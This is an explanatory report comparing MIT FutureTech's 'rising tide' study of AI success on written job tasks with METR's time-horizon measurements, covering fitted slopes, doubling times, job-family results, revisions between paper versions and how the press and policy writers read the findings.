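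A task's length also depends on who does it. On some of METR's internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an established employee's context.

The November update included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which AI companies reward models for correct results, is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so rapid progress on those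 tasks may not carry over to other tasks at the same speed.

METR does not appear to have replied to the MIT paper. In January 2026, however, one of the original METR study's main authors had already cautioned that many people overstated the precision of the horizons and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support (METR, 2026). The author still stood by the core results.

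## The case for a rising tide

For the agents METR tested, the log-odds of success fall by about 2 whenever a task becomes ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to written job tasks and found a drop of only 0.27. Their case for a rising tide rests on this shallow slope and on evidence that newer models have raised the line by a similar amount at every task length.

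### A nearly flat curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the study's basic equation to all 60,845 ratings, pooling every model and occupation, and estimated a slope β of −0.269 (standard error 0.017, 95% confidence interval about −0.30 to −0.24).

With this slope, a 60% success rate would drop by 6.6 percentage points if tasks became ten times longer. Across the confidence interval, the drop ranges from about 6 to 7.5 points. For success to fall from 60% to 50%, tasks would have to become 32 times longer, for example going from 15 minutes to eight hours. With a slope of −2, success would fall that far if tasks went from 15 to 24 minutes.

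Comparing with Ord's constant failure rate makes the gap even wider. A model that succeeded at 60% of one-hour tasks would then succeed at 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%, of ten-hour tasks.

The week-long leadership programme fits the paper's explanation that long written tasks contain few extra steps that depend on each other. The programme has many parts, but a weak mentoring plan doesn't make the selection criteria worse.

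The first version of the paper, which reported a pooled slope of −0.31, included several checks on that result. One check used success rates directly instead of log-odds. The authors sorted the tasks into ten bands of duration, equally wide on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line to the average success rates. The rate fell by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in duration, and the line fitted the ten averages almost perfectly. An equation derived from a different assumption about how fatal errors build up also gave a flat curve.

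In other checks, allowing each model its own average success rate left the slope almost unchanged, while allowing each occupation its own average flattened it to −0.22. Some of the original slope therefore came from differences between occupations, since models tended to do worse in occupations with longer tasks.

Task duration is a poor guide to whether any particular answer will succeed. The basic equation in the paper's first version scored 0.0085 on a common measure of fit, where 0 means no predictive value. The low score may mean that duration has little to do with success, although errors in the ratings or the estimated durations could also weaken the relationship. Stricter quality thresholds lower the success rate at every duration but leave the curve about as flat.

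### Success across job families

A rising tide should also reach many kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues grouped occupations into job families, such as management or healthcare support, and fitted a separate curve relating success to task length for each. In the revised version, success rates range from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The slopes range from −0.39 to values statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the steepest slope implies a drop of only about 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50%, when tasks become ten times longer.

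The first version listed 22 job families. The selection below shows how the results varied in that smaller sample.

| Job family (first version) | Ratings | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% | −0.13 |
| Construction and extraction | 210 | 71.0% | 0.23 |
| Transportation and material moving | 245 | 70.6% | −0.02 |
| Personal care and service | 485 | 68.9% | −0.93 |
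| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,395 | 65.9% | −0.20 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% | −0.17 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% | −0.25 |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | −0.31 |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | −0.04 |

This ranking puts builders and drivers near the top and managers near the bottom, which would be absurd if it showed which jobs AI could take over. The physical trades score well because the study tested only the part of their work that a model can do in writing. A model can write a good troubleshooting guide for a boiler, for example, but can't replace the valve. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) attributes the high score in repair work to its administrative side, such as troubleshooting and documentation.

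The exercises also differed in difficulty, since a repairer's scenario did not have to be as demanding as a lawyer's. Axios attributes the low legal score to the need for precision, judgement and strategic guidance. That is plausible, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm it. Lawyers may also be stricter judges than repairers.

In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass calls performance "surprisingly similar across many job families" and treats this as part of the rising-tide pattern. Performance is similar in that models produce usable answers in every family and fail often in every family. But the type of work affects a model's chance of success much more than the length of the task does. The 19-point gap between legal and repair work is about three times the effect of making a task ten times longer, which on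 the pooled curve corresponds to making it a thousand times longer.

An individual slope that the data can't distinguish from zero isn't necessarily flat. In the first version, the 120 ratings for repair work came from only about 24 task instances, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from about −1.3 to 1.0, so the true curve could be fairly steep. The larger families provide better evidence. Management and computing each had more than 1,900 ratings, and their slopes were −0.31 and −0.25, close to the pooled figure.

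Personal care and service was the one clear exception to the general pattern in the first version, and the authors singled it out. With its slope of −0.93, success would fall from 60% to 37% on tasks ten times longer. The exception disappeared with the larger sample in the revised version, where no job family has a slope steeper than −0.39.

These success rates are also averages over all 41 models, old and new. Murray thinks the differences between job families suggest that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations, but they could equally arise if models had started at different levels in different occupations and were improving at the same rate in all of them.

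### Larger models and newer models

To see how the flat curve has moved, Mertens and colleagues compared models above and below 100 billion parameters, and models from 2025 with earlier ones.

Larger models and newer models both did better overall, but their advantages followed different patterns. The figures below are calculated from the fitted equations in the paper's first version.

| Task duration | Advantage of larger over smaller models | Advantage of newer over older models |
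|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 1 hour | 9.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 8 hours | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 40 hours | 6.4 points | 8.1 points |

Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. Their slope was −0.36, compared with −0.26 for smaller models, a statistically significant difference. Newer and older models had almost identical slopes (−0.31 and −0.32), so the newer models' advantage in log-odds was nearly the same at every task duration.

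Large models make up 14 of the 25 newer models but only 6 of the 16 older ones, so the researchers also estimated the effects of size and newness in a single equation. Size still helped most on short tasks, and newness still helped about equally at all task lengths. At the median task length of two and a half hours, the advantage of newer models was about a fifth smaller than when size was not accounted for, so some of their apparent progress came from more of them being large.

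The comparison by date is the most important evidence here, because the rising tide is a claim about change over time. A company can choose between large and small models on any given day, but workers have to deal with the difference between one year's models and the next year's. A flat curve at one date doesn't rule out an abrupt change before it, but the older models' curve was as flat as the newer models' curve. If older models had handled only short tasks and newer ones had suddenly caught up on long tasks, the older curve would have been steep.

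Parallel movement would not be enough without the flatness, because METR's steep curves also seem to keep roughly the same shape as they move.

The slopes may not be exactly equal. The margin of error allows a difference of about 0.09 in either direction, though even that would leave both curves flat by METR's standards. Fitting a straight line would show whether gains were larger for shorter or longer tasks, but it would hide a surge confined to medium-length tasks.

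### How fast success is rising

To measure the pace, Mertens and colleagues used only frontier models and added the release date to the equation:

log-odds of success = α + δ × R + β × log₁₀(T)

R is the model's release date in years, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. The equation assumes that this gain is the same at every task duration. The researchers tested the assumption by letting the slope change over time, and found no statistically significant change. They also fitted each quarter separately, and the results were less precise but showed a consistent pattern.

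In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. In the paper's first version, success rates rose by 8 to 11 percentage points over those five quarters for tasks that take between five minutes and 24 hours. By the end, the models succeeded at about 79% of the five-minute tasks and 60% of the 24-hour ones.

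Long tasks gained slightly more because they started closer to 50%. If log-odds rise by a constant δ each year, the success rate p rises by about δ × p × (1 − p) a year. The first version estimated δ at 0.37, or about 9 points a year when p is 50% and 6 points when it is 80%. A model's progress therefore appears to slow as its success rate approaches 100%, even if its log-odds keep rising at the same rate.

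The authors also measure the pace by how long the failure rate takes to halve, which is 2.2 to 2.8 years in the revised version. At 2.5 years, a failure rate of 35% would fall to about 27% after one year and 17.5% after two and a half. Halving times are shortest for short tasks, which models already do best. The authors calculated them from the change over one year starting in December 2024, the middle of the period. On the fitted curve, halving times shorten as success rises.

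AI is improving quickly at the written parts of many jobs at once. Mertens and colleagues infer that workers will be able to see some of what is coming, because models will be fairly good at a task for some time before they are nearly perfect at it. They add that gradual change doesn't necessarily protect workers. Someone who notices the improvement may still have no other job to move to, or too little time to retrain.

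### Why the doubling time can mislead

The revised version also reports that the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 2.7 months, faster than either of METR's estimates for software tasks. This difference does not necessarily mean that AI is improving faster at ordinary written work than at programming.

The authors warn against relying on this measure, because the doubling time depends on the slope as well as on the improvement. In the trend equation, it is

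doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) × |β| / δ

or about 3.6 times the steepness of the curve divided by the yearly gain in log-odds. In the first version, the frontier models' slope was −0.387 and their yearly gain was 0.369, which gives the published 3.8 months.

A flatter curve therefore shortens the doubling time even when the models improve no faster. The hypothetical curves below all start at a 60% success rate on some task.

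| Slope | Yearly gain in log-odds | Doubling time | Success rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.05 | 2.2 months | 61% |
| −0.27 | 0.36 | 2.7 months | 68% |
| −2.00 | 1.03 | 7.0 months | 81% |

Success on the task rises by 21 points on the steep curve, which has the longest doubling time, and hardly at all on the nearly flat curve, which has the shortest. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. An employer wants to know how often a model's answer will be usable, and a doubling time doesn't show that without the slope.

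A single figure for the yearly change in success rate also describes progress badly when the curve is steep, because the change may be close to zero at one task duration and very large at another. The horizon is a better summary in that case. Each measure suits the shape of curve that the researchers using it found.

### What changed between the two versions

The first version drew press attention in April 2026, and its figures still circulate. Even Murray, writing about the revised results, gives a success rate of more than 70% for repair work, which matches the first version's 72.5%, not the revised 69.0%.

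| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| O*NET tasks | just over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Pooled slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Success by job family | 46.8–72.5% | 49.8–69.0% |
| Frontier success, 2024-Q2 to 2025-Q3 | about 50% to 65%, on tasks of about three hours | about 60% to above 70%, on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Failure-rate halving time | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
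| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Several of these changes are smaller than they look. The headline success rates refer to tasks of different lengths, and the first version's trend equation already gives about 60% and 70% for tasks of an hour and a half. For three-hour tasks in mid-2024, the equation gives about 57%, so the first version's reported 50% seems too low for its data.

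The projections are for different years. Another year of progress at the first version's pace would raise the 80–95% range to about 85–96%, which accounts for most of the difference. Both ranges assume that the recent trend continues.

The doubling time fell by 29%, but the failure-rate halving time fell by only about a tenth. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from a flatter curve rather than faster improvement, the problem the authors had warned about.

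A change in how the researchers collected ratings may explain part of the flatter slope. In the first version, about a quarter of the ratings came from evaluators who saw the answers in random order. Their ratings gave a slope of −0.22, compared with −0.34 for the fixed order. Random-order ratings make up 79% of the revised sample. If the gap between the two slopes persisted, this larger share would have flattened the pooled slope even with no change in the models.

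The main conclusions held with more than three times as many ratings. Success still falls only slightly as tasks get longer, newer models are still better at both short and long tasks, and frontier models are still improving quickly. The spread between job families narrowed, as expected when small samples grow. In October 2026, Thompson was still telling Lorica that AI's effect on most occupations may unfold gradually rather than as a sudden shock.

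## How the findings have been read

Most press accounts of the study treated the rising tide as good news, and its lead author encouraged that reading. Others see the same finding as a warning, because AI progress on nearly every written task leaves workers few other kinds of work to move to. Some readers doubt that the result applies much beyond the tasks tested.

### Time to prepare

"The key point is that this gives us time," Mertens told Murray. He said people have a window to adapt because the change is gradual.

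The trend equation gives a rough estimate of that window. At the first version's yearly gain of 0.37 in log-odds, models would take nearly five years to go from a 60% success rate to 90% on tasks of a given length. On a steep curve like METR's, with a slope of −2 and a horizon that doubles every seven months, the same rise would take about 21 months. Five years is long enough for a college to change what it teaches and for a worker who has watched the models improve to train for something else.

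Journalists mostly read the findings as reassuring. Bove (2026), in Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, thought the study would probably reassure workers who feared that AI would soon replace them. Nick Lichtenberg, also in Fortune, described "a slow, rising flood" rather than an overnight apocalypse, in a passage that MIT News picked out. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) also emphasised the extra time to adapt. In a passage excerpted by the news aggregator Briefly, ZDNET added that even slightly more time could make a huge difference to how many workers get the chance to learn new skills. Krass called the pattern "ultimately good news".

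Mertens gave Murray another reason for calm, one that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Many jobs include tasks that language models can't do, so he expects companies to divide work between people and AI rather than eliminate whole occupations.

The word "slow" comes from journalists. In the full announcement from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab (CSAIL), *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), Thompson warned that tides could still rise quickly, though he expected people who monitor progress to see it coming. Frontier models had passed 70% on tasks of an hour and a half by the third quarter of 2025. From 70%, the same trend reaches 90% in a little over three and a half years, and more than one of those years has already passed.

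Jobs may not change gradually even if AI models improve gradually. Thompson and his colleague Damian Saccocio argue in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that firms will hand work to AI when it costs less than a person. If many firms reach that point at about the same time, workers could still face a sudden change.

### Few places to move to

In the revised version, Mertens and colleagues call the pattern a "double-edged sword" because workers and governments have several years to prepare, but few text-based tasks offer refuge.

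In a "crashing wave," success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so models would still fail at most very long tasks and people could move toward longer work. In a "rising tide," success rates fall only slightly with length, which leaves long tasks nearly as exposed as short ones. Changing fields would not help much either, because even in legal work, which had the lowest success rate in the revised results, evaluators accepted about half of the answers. The safer tasks are mostly outside the study, among those that GPT-4 screened out, but an accountant can't quickly retrain as a surgeon or an equipment repairer.

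Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed this breadth in his newsletter Import AI. He expected "a general rising tide of automation appearing in most places and continually getting better". The Substack essay *Rising Tides* quotes this line and disputes it.

Ayhan Sebin, who heads product incubation at IBM's Software Innovation Lab and was not involved in the study, similarly told the company's publication IBM Think that improvement "quietly raises the floor across everything at once" (reprinted in asapdba's *AI's advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*, 2026). He is enthusiastic about this and describes employees with no programming background who now build their own software. But he also expects experts to become managers of AI agents, and thinks only "the best of the best" will be able to direct and check several at a time. If he is right, a small group of people would be responsible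 for much of the work. He bases his views on what he has seen inside companies, not on measurements.

According to his MIT Sloan profile page, Neil Thompson signed "We Must Act Now", a statement from nearly 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders, including 15 Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy faster than any earlier technology and that policymakers must move equally quickly. The statement is about AI in general, not the MIT study. Still, signing it is consistent with believing in a rising tide, since a rising tide gives advance notice that is useful only if somebody acts on it.

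The case for alarm depends on how much of each job consists of text-based tasks. If AI takes over a few of a nurse's written tasks, the nurse doesn't need to move to a safer occupation.

### Doubts about scope

*Rising Tides* praises the study's methods but argues that Clark gave it the most optimistic possible reading. The essay, drafted with help from several AI models, makes three main objections.

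The first objection is to the selection of tasks. The result covers only text-heavy tasks that passed a screening by GPT-4, which relied partly on guesses about future products. The writer concludes that the "rising tide" is harder to see in manual occupations, in work that can't tolerate errors and in open-ended intellectual work such as humanities research.

Another objection is that a legal brief or an engineering calculation may meet the quality bar of "minimally sufficient" and still need someone to verify all of it, which uses up the time the model saved.

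The last objection concerns the evaluators. Prolific advertises its services to AI developers, so participants may have guessed that they were grading AI, even though the researchers didn't tell them, and adjusted their standards. The essay also includes a suggestion from Anthropic's model Claude that tired or generous grading of long tasks may have made the curve look flatter than it is.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Mertens and colleagues themselves limit their claims to text-centred work, so applying the success rates to all work goes beyond the study. But they did include manual occupations, testing the written side of construction, repair and farming. They also had no rule against the humanities. They told GPT-5 to avoid academic demands that would be unusual in the occupation, so a historian's exercise could still be scholarly. Evaluators who guessed that a machine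 wrote the answers could have been harsher or kinder as a result, so this objection doesn't show that the success rates are too high.

The essay's reply to Clark, that near-perfect performance may be years away, is also weaker than it looks, because Clark wrote only that automation would keep getting better. His use of the word "automation" is more open to challenge, since the researchers never observed a workplace adopting anything. But he was following the paper, whose abstract calls rising tides "the primary form of AI automation" even though the study measured how often evaluators accepted an answer. Much of the confusion about the study comes from this choice of words.

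### The study in a policy argument

In May 2026, Ethan Wham wrote about the study on Project DISCO, the blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Wham began with public worry about jobs, citing a February Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. In that survey, 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years.

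Wham answered this worry with two MIT FutureTech studies. He concluded from the rising-tide paper that AI's "labor market impact appears to be unfolding broadly and consistently" rather than in sudden shocks. He used the other study, David Autor and Thompson's work on expertise, to argue that AI may be most valuable when it makes human skills worth more. He wrote that together the studies suggest AI is more likely to reshape work than to eliminate it suddenly and on a mass scale, and that AI can support wage growth and new careers if people deploy it thoughtfully. He also cited evidence that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

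The historical evidence is a fair reason to expect new kinds of work, but the rising-tide study can't support the claim about the labor market because it measured the quality of models' answers, not what happened to anyone's job. Autor and Thompson's findings are also more mixed than Wham's summary suggests. As Krass explains it, automation that removes an occupation's less expert tasks raises wages but reduces employment, while automation that removes its expert tasks lowers wages but increases employment.

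Wham also drew on a framework by Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in which AI can extend workers' abilities. Acemoglu, Johnson and Thompson, whose research Wham used to calm the debate, have all signed "We Must Act Now", which urges governments to act quickly.

### Press claims checked against the paper

Axios reported that AI models could complete roughly 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025. In the first version of the paper, those figures are frontier models' success rates on tasks that take a person about three to four hours, not shares of all text-based tasks. Bove made the same mistake with the 65% figure.

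Even for tasks of the same length, a success rate is different from the share of tasks that models can complete reliably. A rate of 65% could mean that models always succeed at 65% of the tasks and always fail at the rest, or that they succeed 65% of the time at every task. An employer could hand over many tasks completely in the first case, but would have to check every answer in the second. Mertens warned Murray's readers not to treat the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

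Bove also read too much into the highest rating. In the first version, the chance that an answer would score 9 stayed below 50% at every task length, falling from about 36% for one-minute tasks to about 24% for eight-hour ones. He inferred that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires several steps, creativity or precision. But the scale measures how good an answer is, not how complicated the task was. A 9 means the answer is better than an average worker's, so an average worker wouldn't score a 9 either.

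Several smaller errors also circulated.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What the study did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Task duration is the time the AI had | Bove | It is the time a person would need, as estimated by the evaluator |
| A human manager judged the answers | Briefly's excerpt from ZDNET | Workers judged how a hypothetical manager would see them |
| The results cover more than 11,000 tasks | Bove | 11,536 tasks qualified, but the first version had ratings for just over 3,000 |
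| Success rates rose by up to 11 points a year | Bove | They rose by 8 to 11 points over five quarters, or about 6 to 9 a year |
| 63% of the tasks that US workers do are text-based | MIT CSAIL's announcement | 62.6% of O*NET's task statements passed a screen for time savings of more than 10% |
| 17,000 workers took part | Some accounts of the first version | 17,205 is the number of ratings, and each participant gave at least five, so there were at most about 3,400 participants |

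Two of these misreadings come partly from the paper's own wording. Its first version refers to data on "more than 11,000 labor market tasks", and its introduction describes the gain of 8 to 11 points as annual, although the results section gives it for the whole period. The 63% can't be read as a share of the country's work, because O*NET's task statements are not weighted by how many people do each task or for how long.

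The headline of HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reverses the study's finding, but the article describes a smooth rise that people can see in advance and contrasts it with Amodei's faster forecast.

Claims about employment went furthest beyond the evidence. Axios opened by saying the research shows that AI is "not going to replace [workers] en masse", and ended by saying that the study challenges the idea of a sudden employment cliff. But Mertens and colleagues had no data on hiring, layoffs or wages, and they note that automating tasks could raise or lower both pay and employment in an occupation. The article's only employment figure, that AI was a stated reason for 10% of job cuts in February, comes from outside the study.

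### Where the readings part

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has grouped the views in the wider debate about AI and work. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to change work over several decades or longer. The "alarmed", among them Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect a large, rapid effect that is bad for workers. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more opportunities for people than it removes. All three groups could accept the MIT success rates, because they disagree about what happens after a model can do a task.

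The disagreements over the study itself come down to these factual questions:

- Would workers on a steep curve really get less warning than workers on a flat one?
- Is the curve flat because models handle long tasks nearly as well as short ones, or because of how evaluators estimated durations and rated answers?
- How much time does a minimally sufficient answer save once someone has checked it?
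- Do models do as well when they have to find the information, work with files and deal with other people?
- Will success rates keep rising at the recent pace until 2030?
- Do employers adopt AI little by little as it improves, or do many of them switch at once when it becomes cheap and reliable enough?

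## Whether a steep curve means sudden change

Mertens and colleagues argue that a steep curve brings "harsh surprises", because workers would see models quickly go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding. Yet in the invented example that introduced the wave and the tide, success on one-hour tasks rose from 60% to 92% on both curves, so someone who does only one-hour tasks would have noticed no difference. The slope compares short and long tasks on a single date and doesn't measure how quickly success on the same task changes over the years, which is what a worker experiences.

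### From doubling time to yearly gain

In the study's trend equation, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed duration rise by δ for each year later a model is released, whatever the slope β is. The revised estimate of δ for frontier models is 0.411, so their odds of success grow by about half each year, whether the task takes five minutes or a week.

The slope matters when researchers express progress as a doubling time. The time horizon doubles once newer models have made up the log-odds lost when a task becomes twice as long, which is |β| × log₁₀(2). For a doubling time of D months, the formula given earlier can therefore be rearranged as

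yearly gain in log-odds = |β| × log₁₀(2) × 12 / D

For the study's frontier models, a slope of −0.308 and a doubling time of 2.7 months give a yearly gain of 0.41, which matches the published estimate.

Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% means raising its log-odds from −2.20 to +2.20, a difference of 4.39. At a gain of 0.411 a year, frontier models would take about 10.7 years to do this, or between 9.8 and 11.8 years given the margin of error on δ. These times and those below were calculated for this report from published estimates, and neither research group has reported them.

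Most of that rise lies outside the study's data. On the fitted curve for mid-2024, success ran from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on tasks of about five days, so the study did not observe these tasks starting from 10%. The rise from 50% to 80% is closer to what the researchers observed and would take 3.4 years.

### Which slope to use for METR

The MIT researchers also fitted METR's data and report a slope of −1.08, or −0.99 without the shortest tasks. At a slope of −1.08, the success rate takes 7.9 years to rise from 10% to 90% if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 4.5 years if it doubles every four months. Seven months is METR's trend since 2019, and four months is close to the 131 days that METR (2026) measured for models released since 2023.

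On these figures, METR's software tasks change only somewhat faster than the MIT study's written ones. But this comparison depends on the units of the −1.08 and on whether it comes from separate fits for each model or one fit to all of them, and the paper doesn't state either.

The LessWrong post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* helps clarify the units. Its writer ran METR's code, which uses base-2 logarithms, and listed the coefficients for 14 models, which range from −0.49 for GPT-2 to −0.78 for a version of GPT-3.5. The line for Claude Sonnet 3.7 has an intercept of 4.13 and a coefficient of −0.70, so it reaches even odds where the base-2 logarithm of the duration is 5.9. This corresponds to 60 minutes, close to METR's published horizon of 59 minutes. With natural logarithms, it would be about six hours.

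The coefficients therefore give the change in log-odds per doubling of duration. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the slopes are −1.6 to −2.6 per tenfold increase, with a median of about −1.9. They may be slightly too shallow, because the modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had flattened all its curves a little. When METR then tried giving every model the same slope, its horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 again implied a slope of about −1.9.

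All of these models have steeper slopes than −1.08. If the MIT figure is per tenfold increase, it must come from fitting all the models together. Pooling them flattens the curve because their horizons range from seconds to hours. On a five-minute task, GPT-2 almost always fails and o3 usually succeeds, so the average over models changes slowly with duration even though each model's success rate drops quickly.

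The −1.08 figure could also be per unit of natural logarithm, which would make it −2.5 per tenfold increase and shorten the two waiting times to 3.4 and 2.0 years. This is less likely, because the MIT researchers used −1.08 as the true slope in a simulation with their own equation, which uses base-10 logarithms.

This calculation needs the slope of a single model's curve rather than a pooled slope, because the doubling time measures how fast the curve moves from one model to the next. The MIT slope of −0.308 meets this requirement fairly well because the trend equation accounts for release dates. The researchers also fitted each model separately and found that, with few exceptions, the individual curves were not systematically steeper than the pooled one.

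The table uses a rounded slope of −2 for METR's separate fits.

| Estimate | Slope | Doubling time | Yearly gain in log-odds | From 50% to 80% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, frontier models | −0.308 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 3.4 years | 10.7 years |
| METR, MIT's re-estimate | −1.08 | 7 months | 0.56 | 2.5 years | 7.9 years |
| METR, MIT's re-estimate | −1.08 | 4 months | 0.98 | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
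| METR, separate fits | −2 | 7 months | 1.03 | 1.3 years | 4.3 years |
| METR, separate fits | −2 | 4 months | 1.81 | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| METR, separate fits | −2 | 2.9 months | 2.49 | 7 months | 1.8 years |

Toby Ord's earlier calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports the METR rows. He pointed out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. That gap is two doublings of seven months each, so in 14 months models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they now succeed 50% of the time. The formula also gives 14 months with that model's slope of −2.3.

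### How far the two studies differ

At METR's long-run pace, success on a given software task rises about two and a half times as fast as success on a given written task in the MIT study. METR's curve is 6.5 times as steep, but the MIT horizon doubles much faster, which offsets more than half of the difference.

The gap is wider when the two studies are compared over the same period. The MIT trend runs from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. For models released since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is nearly the same as the MIT figure. The speeds of change then differ by almost as much as the slopes do, and success rates on the software tasks change about six times as fast.

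Mertens and colleagues are right that models' success rates have changed more suddenly on METR's tasks than on theirs, and the slope of −1.08 in their paper understates the difference. But even at the fastest pace in the table, models take nearly two years to go from 10% to 90% success. For that to happen in one year with a slope of −2, the horizon would have to double every seven weeks.

A steep curve alone wouldn't produce this speed. If METR's time horizon doubled only every 18 months, change would be as slow with its steep curve as with the MIT study's flat one.

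The MIT paper's account of failure gives another reason not to infer the speed of change from the steepness of the curve. There, the slope is −γ/σ, where γ measures how quickly longer tasks add dependent steps and σ measures how unpredictable a model's failures are. The yearly gain is ρ/σ, where ρ is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the number of steps a model typically completes. A larger γ or a smaller σ makes the curve steeper, but only the smaller σ also increases the yearly gain.

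If only γ differed, models would improve at a worker's task equally fast whether the curve was steep or flat. METR's higher yearly gain must therefore come from either more predictable failures or faster growth in the number of steps.

Nguyen and Fithian avoided the problem by using METR's data to plot success against release date at seven fixed durations between 15 seconds and 16 hours. Their fitted curve has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide, and workers would barely notice a model's horizon growing from 4 minutes to 15.

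The waiting times also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. METR cautions that its 20% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, since they come from the same two-parameter fit as the 50% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, its 80% horizon rose from a little over one hour to more than two, and the slope steepened from about −1.4 to about −2.1. The change from failure to success near the horizon may therefore be quicker than the published curves imply.

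Sudden change can still come with warning. Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon and a slope of −2, and someone's work consists of 40-hour tasks. The model succeeds at only about 14% of them, but its horizon would reach 40 hours after three doublings, which would take one year at four months each. Tracking the horizon would give this person more warning than tracking only the success rate on their own tasks.

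### How abrupt changes can produce a smooth average

All these calculations describe average success over many tasks of the same length. A worker does particular tasks, and AI's success at each of them can change suddenly even while the average rises smoothly.

In a hypothetical set of 100 different one-hour tasks, models always fail each task until some date and always succeed afterwards. At the start, they already succeed at 10 of the tasks. The others switch from failure to success on different dates, timed so that the average success rate follows the MIT trend.

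| Years from the start | Tasks switched | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 37 | 37% |
| 6 | 57 | 57% |
| 8 | 75 | 75% |
| 10 | 87 | 87% |

Even in the busiest year only about ten tasks switch, so the average rises gradually, like a tide, but nobody who does one of these tasks sees a gradual improvement. If long tasks switch only slightly later than short ones on average, the success–duration curve will also be flat. Both of the study's main findings are therefore compatible with abrupt change in individual tasks, and equally compatible with 100 tasks whose success rates all climb together from 10% to 87%.

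Repeated runs on software tasks, such as METR's runs of GPT-5, show that the truth lies between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, across all of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, every run of a system on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time if task length alone set the chance of success and the runs were independent. The runs actually agreed 83% of the time.

Success on an individual task can also jump from one model to the next. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, on the six public tasks that the older model did not always complete. Success rose from 0% to 83% on one task and from 0% to 100% on another. Two more tasks started at 25%, and one rose to 86% and the other to 100%. Of the last two, one rose from 50% to 100% and one stayed at 0%. With a slope of −2 and the measured growth in the horizon, success on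 a task that starts at 25% would rise to only about 40%.

These six tasks are not a fair sample, because METR singled them out to explain why Opus 4.6 did unusually well on its public tasks. Most involve optimisation, which the model is especially good at. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on them. The tasks still show that success on a single task can jump while the average moves much less.

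METR's published curves are averages of this kind too. Jonas Moss reanalysed its data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and found that they differ a great deal. In a reply, a METR researcher agreed that accounting for these differences and for errors in the human completion times would make the slopes steeper. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's curve for a task of average difficulty had an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with 42 minutes on METR's curve.

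If both curves have the 50% horizon of 320 minutes that METR gives for Opus 4.5, the slope is about −3.0 for a task of average difficulty and −1.6 for METR's average over tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, success rises from 10% to 90% in 1.6 years on the steeper curve and 3.1 years on the other. A worker whose task is typical for its length would then see the change happen about twice as fast as METR's curve suggests.

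### What the job families rule out

The revised MIT paper contains a partial test for written work. Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models within each job family, using only tasks that both groups had attempted. Performance improved by a similar amount in most job families, with a few exceptions.

This rules out one kind of crashing wave, in which nearly all the progress between the two groups of models occurred in a few fields, such as computing. It also makes a change in the mix of tasks an unlikely explanation for the overall improvement.

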